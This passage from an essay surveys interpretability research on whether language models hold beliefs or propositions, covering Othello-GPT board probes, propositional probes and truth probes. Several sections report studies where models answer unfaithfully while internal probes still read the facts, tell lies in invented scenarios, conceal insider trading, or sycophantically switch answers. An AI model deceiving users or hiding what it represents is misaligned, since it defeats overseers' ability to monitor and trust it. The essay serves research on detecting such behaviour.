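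They give three separate arguments that language models contain no suitable states. The first is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the initial vector, before the layers revise it to fit the context. The second is that a transformer could process proteins or the brain activity of a fish in the same way, and has no means of detecting that its data are words. But none of the theories above requires a state to carry information about what kind of data it came from. The third is that models learn only to predict tokens, even in fine-tuning, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny.

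Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* text had all the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They argue from this that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether text makes sense.

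This case resembles the one in which two teams ended up with identical networks, although one team trained on wolves and the other on snow. Anyone who thinks a difference in content requires a difference inside the system will conclude that these networks have no definite content. But on a causal or teleological theory, we should expect identical networks with different histories to differ in content, so the example gives supporters of these theories no reason to abandon them.

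## Decoding a situation: board positions and propositions

Board games are good for testing claims about content because anyone who knows the rules can work out what the right content would be. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves therefore determines the position, but the position is hard to work out from the list because a disc may change colour several times.

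### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. They didn't give it the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network.

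To check that the network was not acting as a look-up table, Li and colleagues trained another version on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, while probes of the same kind got 26.2% wrong on the untrained network. Even random weights pass on some information about which moves have occurred, and a flexible probe might work out the board from that. If these probes could do so, they should have done well on both networks. The comparison isn't perfect, since random weights may also make the moves harder to recover.

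To find out whether the network used the board encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited that board. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the activations until it read a black one. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the original colour. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with those same legal moves.

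The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59 without an edit. The network can't have learned its responses to those boards from examples. These results also bear on Harding's third condition for representation, that a state could be wrong. After an edit, the activations encode E6 as black when the moves so far make it white, and the network predicts moves that fit a board where E6 is black.

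### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracies at any layer were as follows.

| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy (%) |
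|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

The two linear results can differ so much because a disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is. We can write ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and turn as +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when the two numbers are the same and white when they differ. Any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white cases, so a linear probe can't put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. If the network encodes ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe can read ownership directly but can't combine the two into colour.

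The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. They also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, as we would expect if the network computes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

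Someone who stopped after the first linear probes might have concluded that the network had no simple encoding of the board. Nanda and colleagues draw the lesson that researchers can project their own categories onto a network. "The disc on E6 is black" and "the disc on E6 is mine" are both true of the same disc whenever it is black and Black is about to move. But they present the disc differently, and only the second stays true when the colours and the turn are both reversed. Linear decoding alone doesn't prove that the network's state has the second content. The attention heads make this more likely, because they show that the network itself separates the two players' moves in this way.

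### A board or a set of local rules?

If Othello-GPT computed its moves from an internal representation of the board, that representation should be complete before the moves are. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer at which the network's predictions were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions were often all legal before the board was complete, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

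A simpler method may be enough by then. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule that combines "this square is empty" with something about its neighbours could do well without the whole position. Nanda and colleagues don't identify such rules. Edits to the network's internal board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, leaving 0.11 errors against 1.99, so they don't conclude that the board has stopped mattering. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, and perhaps uses simple ones in early layers and corrects the results with the board in later layers. If so, "Othello-GPT uses a board" is true but incomplete, and a probe that reads the board in a late position may be reading something that made little difference to the predicted move.

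In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) asked whether other networks learn the same thing. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling if the models update an accurate board, since the position after a model's own first move should be an ordinary one.

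In their main test, Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. This test used no probes or human labels. When they learned the map without paired examples, the similarity ranged from 72.6% to 97.2% in the results they list, although they report up to 99% in their abstract. They regard this as much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes.

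That seems too generous. The models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so what they shared can't have been an accurate representation of the board that they used well. Two models could also match because both encode which squares are full or how far the game has gone. The comparison shows that different models arrive at similar activations, but the edits to Othello-GPT are better evidence that any of those activations represent a position.

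### Is a decoded square a proposition?

Chalmers treats the Othello results as decoding propositions, such as the proposition that there is a black disc on E4. A sceptic might call "black disc on E4" a feature rather than a proposition, like the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because, as Yetman points out, engineers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. A direction in activation space could be a feature in the first sense and still carry propositional content.

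Each Othello direction concerns a particular square, so in a given position it is already correct or incorrect. The concept of a bridge, by contrast, has to be applied to something, such as an aqueduct, before it can be false. The edits show what the network does when a direction is incorrect.

Whether this makes it a proposition depends partly on what propositions are. On one standard view, they are structures built from concepts, so the proposition that E4 is mine would have one part for E4 and another for being mine. The direction that a probe finds is a single list of weights, and it may not have such parts. On another view, a proposition is a set of possible situations, and the direction easily qualifies because it separates the positions in which E4 is mine from those in which it isn't. Researchers could look for the parts by testing whether the "mine" directions for different squares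 share a component, and whether the three directions for E4 share another. Li and colleagues plotted the probes for different squares and found that they roughly resembled the board's grid. This suggests some map-like structure among the squares, which Chalmers would also accept.

The network's attitude to the position is less clear. A person can believe that a disc is on E4, or merely suppose it while planning a move. Othello-GPT uses its board only to predict moves, so nothing in its behaviour separates believing from supposing. There is also usually no physical board, because a program generated most of the games. "E4 is mine" is correct if the rules, applied to the list of moves, assign the disc on E4 to that player.

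### Decoding who lives where

Othello needs only 64 probes, one for each square, but nobody can train a probe for every sentence a language model can process, because there are indefinitely many. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to solve this problem, using texts about beakers of coloured liquid and a text-based game. Its probes used the same language model to turn a sentence describing a possible state of affairs, such as what the second beaker contains, into a vector. They then compared that vector with the activations for the relevant words in the text.

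Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead build propositions out of parts. They used Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Suppose the passage is "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru."

First, one probe detects names and another detects countries. The country probe has a direction for each country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average for all countries. At each token, it picks the country whose direction best fits the activation, or none if the fit is poor. Together, the two probes identify Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not who lives where.

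The second step uses an earlier finding that activations contain a kind of tag for things that belong together:

activation for "Greg" = vector for Greg + name tag 1

activation for "Italy" = vector for Italy + country tag 1

"Laura" and "Peru" carry tag 2 in the same way. To find the tags, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between tags 1 and 2, so that the model gave the right country only about half the probability when asked where each person lived. Then they found small changes to the activations for a name and a country that would together restore the right answers. These changes lay mostly in 50 of the activations' 5,120 dimensions. When the researchers swapped the values in those dimensions between two names, the model's answers swapped too. The probe pairs each country with the name whose tag best matches its own.

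They trained the probes on simple sentences like these and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly. Each passage contained six facts. In the table, "all six" is the percentage of passages with exactly the right set, and "overlap" is the number of facts in both the decoded set and the true set, divided by the number in either.

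| Test | Probe: all six | Probe: overlap | Asking: all six | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 78 | 40 | 78 |
| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 98 | 99 | 7 | 49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55 | 90 | 4 | 48 |
| Spanish stories, trained to answer wrongly | 9 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

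The overlap on simple sentences fell to 33% when random dimensions replaced the 50. That is the score for getting three of the six facts right, so the probes could still find the words but could not pair them.

The last three rows are the most striking. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the passage, the model's answers became useless, but the probes were as accurate as before. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, and the probes still recovered most of the facts. They conclude that a model can represent a passage faithfully while answering unfaithfully. The first result is perhaps not surprising, since a model has to work out the right answer to give the opposite. The second is more informative, because the training could have damaged how the model reads Spanish but seems to have done so only slightly.

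A test of gender bias gave a less clear result. When passages described people whose occupations went against gender stereotypes, both the probes and the model's answers were less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell less. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model pairs people with properties, before it answers.

The probes also decode less than their output suggests. They find "Greg", "Italy" and a match between them, but not the relation "lives in". The researchers supply that, since in their passages a country is always where someone lives. The method isn't designed to distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg has never lived in Italy", and a monitor that missed the difference would be of little use. So the results support the claim that the model pairs people with countries and uses the pairing to answer, but they give less support to the claim that it has a state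 whose full content is that Greg lives in Italy. Even if it does have such a state, the probe shows what the passage says, and a passage can be fiction.

### Logging thoughts

Chalmers sees this work as a first step towards what he calls thought logging. A thought log would list a system's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and finally the goal of making that move. A better log would add the system's reasons by linking later attitudes to the earlier ones that helped produce them.

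The idea has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires if we knew all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier but allowed only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version remains a thought experiment for people, because nobody knows nearly enough about anyone's brain, but we can know every weight and activation in a neural network. There, we mainly lack a theory for inferring beliefs and desires from them.

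Philosophers call an attitude occurrent if it is active at the time, as when someone looks at the results and judges that France has won more medals than Australia. A dispositional attitude can be inactive, like the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people keep when they are asleep. Chalmers expects to find inactive beliefs of this kind in a network's weights, so a log of activations would not record them.

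If the log also had to include dispositional attitudes, it might never end. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed arguably also believes, dispositionally, that the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting users search for the attitudes that interest them.

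The first suggestion helps less than it seems to, at least if we rely on probes. From activations that encode every square of an Othello board, a flexible enough probe could also decode whether at least one of E4 and E5 is mine, whether I hold more corners than my opponent, and so on without limit. To exclude these, we need to ask which information the system uses. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does with the map depends on that information. Nanda and colleagues tested for use after finding that they could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing this information from the activations changed the predicted moves roughly as we'd expect if the system used it, though less reliably than editing the encoded board did.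 But a test of use won't always separate a proposition from its consequences, since any edit that changes whether E4 is mine may also change whether at least one of E4 and E5 is.

Current methods are a long way from producing a thought log. Ordinary probes need examples labeled with the right answer. They suit belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, need no labels, but they mostly find concepts. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers notes that it often misstates why the model answered as it did and probably omits a lot.

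### Decoders that answer in words

Another way to avoid fixed labels is to train a second language model to read the first one's activations. In LatentQA, and in later systems known as activation oracles, the second model receives activations as part of its input and learns to answer ordinary questions about them. A researcher can ask "What does the model believe about the bridge?" and get a sentence in reply. This looks like the search that Chalmers suggests, since the reply gives a proposition and even an attitude toward it.

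The decoder's answers are hard to interpret because it is good at producing plausible sentences whatever it receives. If the activations for a news report encode only that a bridge is closed, the decoder may answer that the model believes the bridge is closed for repairs, because that is why bridges usually close. The detail about repairs would then come from the decoder's own training. The word "believes" may come from the question, since the decoder could have answered just as easily if asked what the model supposes or fears.

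A subtler problem is that a decoder's reply can be entirely correct and still mislead us about what the model represents. At Othello-GPT's first layer, the activations contain the moves but not yet a full board. A decoder that had learned the rules of Othello could recover the moves, work out the position in its own layers and describe it perfectly. We might then mistake the decoder's inference for something the first layer represents. In the same way, a decoder could recover the text of a report from a model's activations and add conclusions that the model never reached.

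This is an extreme form of the worry that a probe can learn a task on its own. *Probing via Prompting* proposes a method meant to reduce that risk. A decoder with billions of parameters and most of the internet in its training data has far more capacity to learn the task itself than a linear probe does. A similar problem already affects sparse autoencoders. Chalmers mentions a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but Claude itself had interpreted them.

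The controls that Li and colleagues used for Othello-GPT suggest ways to test a decoder of this kind. Researchers could train a fresh decoder on activations from an untrained network, or from the first layer, and see whether it answers just as accurately. They could keep the question fixed, swap in activations from a different report, and check whether the answer changes with them. They could also edit an activation so that it disagrees with the text. If the model's behaviour follows the edit but the decoder still describes the text, its output does not reflect what the model used.

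### Whose belief is it?

Suppose a model processes the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue", and a decoder reports "The cup is blue". This report doesn't show that the model believes the cup is blue. To represent Anna's belief correctly, a state must have the content that Anna believes the cup is blue, which is true if she believes it, whatever colour the cup is. The proposition about the cup is only part of that content, just as "Kill humans" is only part of "Don't kill humans".

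In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models keep a person's belief separate from reality. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had at least 7 billion parameters and could correctly answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's actual color. The researchers looked for small parts of the activations that they could copy from one run to another to change the answer in a predictable way.

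Steele and colleagues found one part of the model, which they call a slot, that holds the colour. Copying it from a run with a different colour changed the model's answer about what Anna thinks. They found the slot using only questions about beliefs, but copying it also changed answers about reality, about nine-tenths as effectively. So nothing in the slot marks the colour as Anna's view. A second part, the router, separates belief from reality and is located at the question. Copying a router from one run into another made the model answer the first run's question about the second run's text, saying "red" where it would have said "blue", without bringing in any colour from the first run. Belief and reality had separate routers, and a router for one had at most 16% of its normal effect on the other.

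A probe trained on the slot might therefore decode "blue" with high accuracy without showing whether the text presents this as a fact or as Anna's mistake. The reality router does not lead to the model's own beliefs either, because "reality" in these experiments is whatever the text says is real. The cup is invented, so the model has no other information about it. A useful follow-up would test sentences such as "Anna believes Sydney is the capital of Australia", where the model's training gives it an answer that may differ from both Anna's and the text's. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found are beliefs. Their texts were also very uniform, and Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that models' representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

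A model may not represent anywhere that Anna believes the cup is blue until someone asks. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They replaced activations at the final token with those from a story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea.

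When they did this late in the network, after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". Between layers 34 and 52 it changed to "beer", which was not the right answer in either story. Prakash and colleagues explain this by proposing that the middle layers hold something like "the first drink mentioned" rather than the drink itself. The model then uses this to retrieve the word from the story, somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

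A probe for drinks at the final token would find little in those middle layers, although the model was about to answer correctly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) obtained a similar result with texts about objects in boxes. Its probes of Llama-3.1-70B's final token found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained. The information is still spread over the words of the story, and the model can put it together when a question requires it. But someone who stopped the model before the question and looked for the belief it attributes to Carla might find only the information from which the model could work it out.

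## Decoding truth: what the probes found and where they failed

Feng and colleagues' probes decode a few kinds of fact stated in a passage. A truth probe would be more general and closer to belief. To build one, researchers give a model true and false statements on many subjects and look for a boundary in its activations between the true ones and the false ones. They call the direction from the false side to the true side a truth direction. If one truth direction worked for every subject, a single probe could read whether the model takes a statement to be true.

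### A classifier for true sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to track whether statements are true because doing so helps predict the text that follows. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model could register that a sentence is false and still have written it, because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. After it has written "Pluto is the smallest", for example, few endings would be true.

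Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and animals. They generated most of them from tables and made false versions by swapping in the wrong value, such as another element's number in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1." They trained a small non-linear network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of the five layers they tried, its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. The same kind of classifier scored 54% when it used BERT's representations of the sentences, so the wording alone doesn't seem to reveal which sentences are true.

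The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. It classified between 56% and 64% of them correctly, depending on the layer. It labeled about 70% of them true, although only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was applying the label "true" to any sentence that seemed plausible. When they used some of these sentences to set a stricter threshold for that label, accuracy at the best layer rose to 71%.

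### Searching without labels

A classifier like this needs statements that people can label. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels, hoping eventually to read a model's latent knowledge even where nobody can check it. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

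CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", x+ is the question followed by "Yes" and x− is the question followed by "No". The model processes both. The researchers then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally they fit a linear probe, p, that makes this loss as small as possible on average:

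loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If it gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" instead, the first term is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and the second is still 0.04, so the loss is the same. The first probe implies that cats are mammals and the second implies that they aren't, but we can't use the loss to choose between them. Even if a probe separated true answers from false ones perfectly, we still couldn't tell from the loss which group was the true one.

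Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no CCS probe could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which reading is correct, because truth and falsehood behave differently when statements are combined. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but one false part is enough to make it false.

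Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would hope to see this if CCS were reading what the model knew. But most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong answers, so they couldn't provide the same test.

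### What happened when researchers added "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods using LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters. Probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell again did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

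| Accuracy (%) on | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated sentences | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated sentences, after extra training | 53–60 | 57–63 |

For the last row, the training data included the un-negated version of every test sentence, along with negated sentences from the other topic, so a probe that had found a representation of truth should have classified the test sentences easily. A probe that had found nothing relevant would have been right about half the time. The probes that scored below 50% had therefore found something, but it often gave the wrong answer when the sentence contained "not".

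The CCS probes scored between 50% and 57%, which is close to the worst possible score. In two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less. Detecting negation gives a very low loss because each pair contains exactly one negated sentence. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

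The numbers from a CCS probe aren't credences either. If a probe gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, the loss is 0.16, all of it from the second term. The loss falls to 0.0001 if the probe gives 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values, however uncertain the model is.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Better training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general argument. To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label with confidence. That rules out statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and socially acceptable to say. A probe that detected any of these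 properties would do as well as one that detected truth.

Researchers can rule out some of these rivals by choosing different statements. "True and contains no negation" is easy to rule out. "Commonly believed" is much harder, because separating it from truth requires statements that most people get wrong, and the people writing the labels may get them wrong too. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, for example, counts it as true that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. When the labels repeat common mistakes, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

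Unsupervised methods don't need labels, but they have the same difficulty. A probe can meet the consistency requirement by tracking whether a statement is both true and commonly believed, because the probability that it is both and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1. Many other combinations would meet the requirement too.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the requirement excludes almost nothing. The swapped values above show roughly why. The loss for a set of questions is an average over the pairs, so swapping the values for only some questions leaves it unchanged. By choosing which to swap, we can make the probe's answers match any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could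 be one or that training would find one.

They therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they gave the model film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods identified the correct claims with good accuracy. Then the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by which of the two words they ended in.

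In a second experiment, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third, the prompt described Alice's views only in general, without giving her opinion of the particular example, and nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion for the relevant examples. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and that CCS then relies on the unjustified assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

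The experiment with Alice's explicit opinion is less damaging than the one with random words. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and it ended with a speaker saying "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A reader guessing what the speaker would say should go along with Alice. The probe may therefore have found the model's prediction of what the speaker would say. That is a relevant feature for a system that predicts text, but it isn't what the model itself takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The slot that Steele and colleagues found gives some support to that expectation, because it holds a colour without marking it as Anna's opinion.

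### Two directions instead of one

Models may still have a representation of truth despite these results. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that models have one and that it is linear. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and new types of statement. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones, and it wasn't clear why.

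Bürger and colleagues explain the failure by proposing that truth affects activations along two directions:

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

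To see what goes wrong, suppose activations have two entries, the topic average is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements might use the weights (1, 2), which separate the true statements from the false ones as widely as any weights of that length can.

| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
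| Paris is in Italy | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe misclassifies both negated statements, while a probe along t_G classifies all four statements correctly. If t_P were (0, 1) and the weights were (1, 1), both negated statements would score 0. So the relative strength of the two directions determines whether such a probe performs at chance on negated statements or swaps true and false, and Levinstein and Herrmann saw both results.

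Researchers usually measure this kind of separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is completely reversed. For LLaMA3-8B, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements combined. It also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in its training data. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from several companies, with up to 27 billion parameters. The classifier they built from the two directions was 94% accurate, both on factual statements and on lies that a model told in invented scenarios.

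In the table, the contribution of t_P is positive for both statements that mention France and negative for both that mention Italy. It seems to track whether Paris and the country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not", so a probe along t_P would miss the negation.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones in almost exactly the wrong order, as expected from the small example.

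Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth. They call what probes detect in early layers a surface feature, which seems slightly unfair because matching Paris with France requires some knowledge of geography. An early layer may encode that the two go together before the model represents what the sentence says about them.

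In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to weaker models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is suggestive, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a success may be only slightly better than chance.

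### How far the best probes generalise

The best current probes transfer well between different kinds of short, clear-cut statements, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They do much worse when the model must reason through several steps, or when its answer depends on pleasing someone.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. They also worked on some earlier tests of dishonesty, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

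The probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model answered a science question, then read that a user with relevant expertise favoured a different answer, and switched to the user's answer. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying. That name is accurate only if the model still takes its first answer to be right. A person might well change their mind on hearing that an expert disagreed, and if the model did the same, a truth probe should stop classifying the new answer as false.

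In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe that detected truth should have had an AUROC near 0, and one that detected whether the model was following the instruction should have had an AUROC near 1. The result of 0.55 suggests that the probes reliably detected neither.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on all of them. So one direction works for every kind of case they collected, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. This is a weaker result than transfer to a new kind, because the joint probe had seen examples of each. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may escape even a probe with very varied training.

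They also explain why some researchers had found almost no similarity between the truth directions for different tasks. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension of the activations equally, but most dimensions hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), and only the first entry of the activations ever changes. Their cosine similarity is only 1/26, or about 0.04, but they always rank statements in the same order. When Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by how much the activations varied, similarity between probes predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for cosine similarity).

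The results on multi-step problems come from the smaller models that Poulis and colleagues studied. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes were nearly perfect on single facts about cities and on pairs of facts. The researchers then tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's internal states therefore held some information about the right answer, but not in the direction the first probe had found. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer such questions when asked, and where it can't, it may have no view for a probe to read.

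*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes to the input also make truth probes perform worse across several families of models, even for models that usually answer correctly in standard tests. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a probe direction almost at right angles to the original one. The usual measure of similarity may exaggerate this change, but transfer between the two prompts also fell sharply at some layers.

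Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, may have found a way to avoid part of this problem. They separate a model's judgement from the word it has to use to express it. For example, a model that judges an answer correct has to say "No" when asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They gave models the same input with different instructions and looked for directions in which the activations regularly differed. Because the input hadn't changed, they took these differences to reflect how the model had to respond. They typically found about eight such directions, without using labels, and then removed them from an ordinary probe trained on "Is the proposed answer correct?" or the equivalent question for other tasks.

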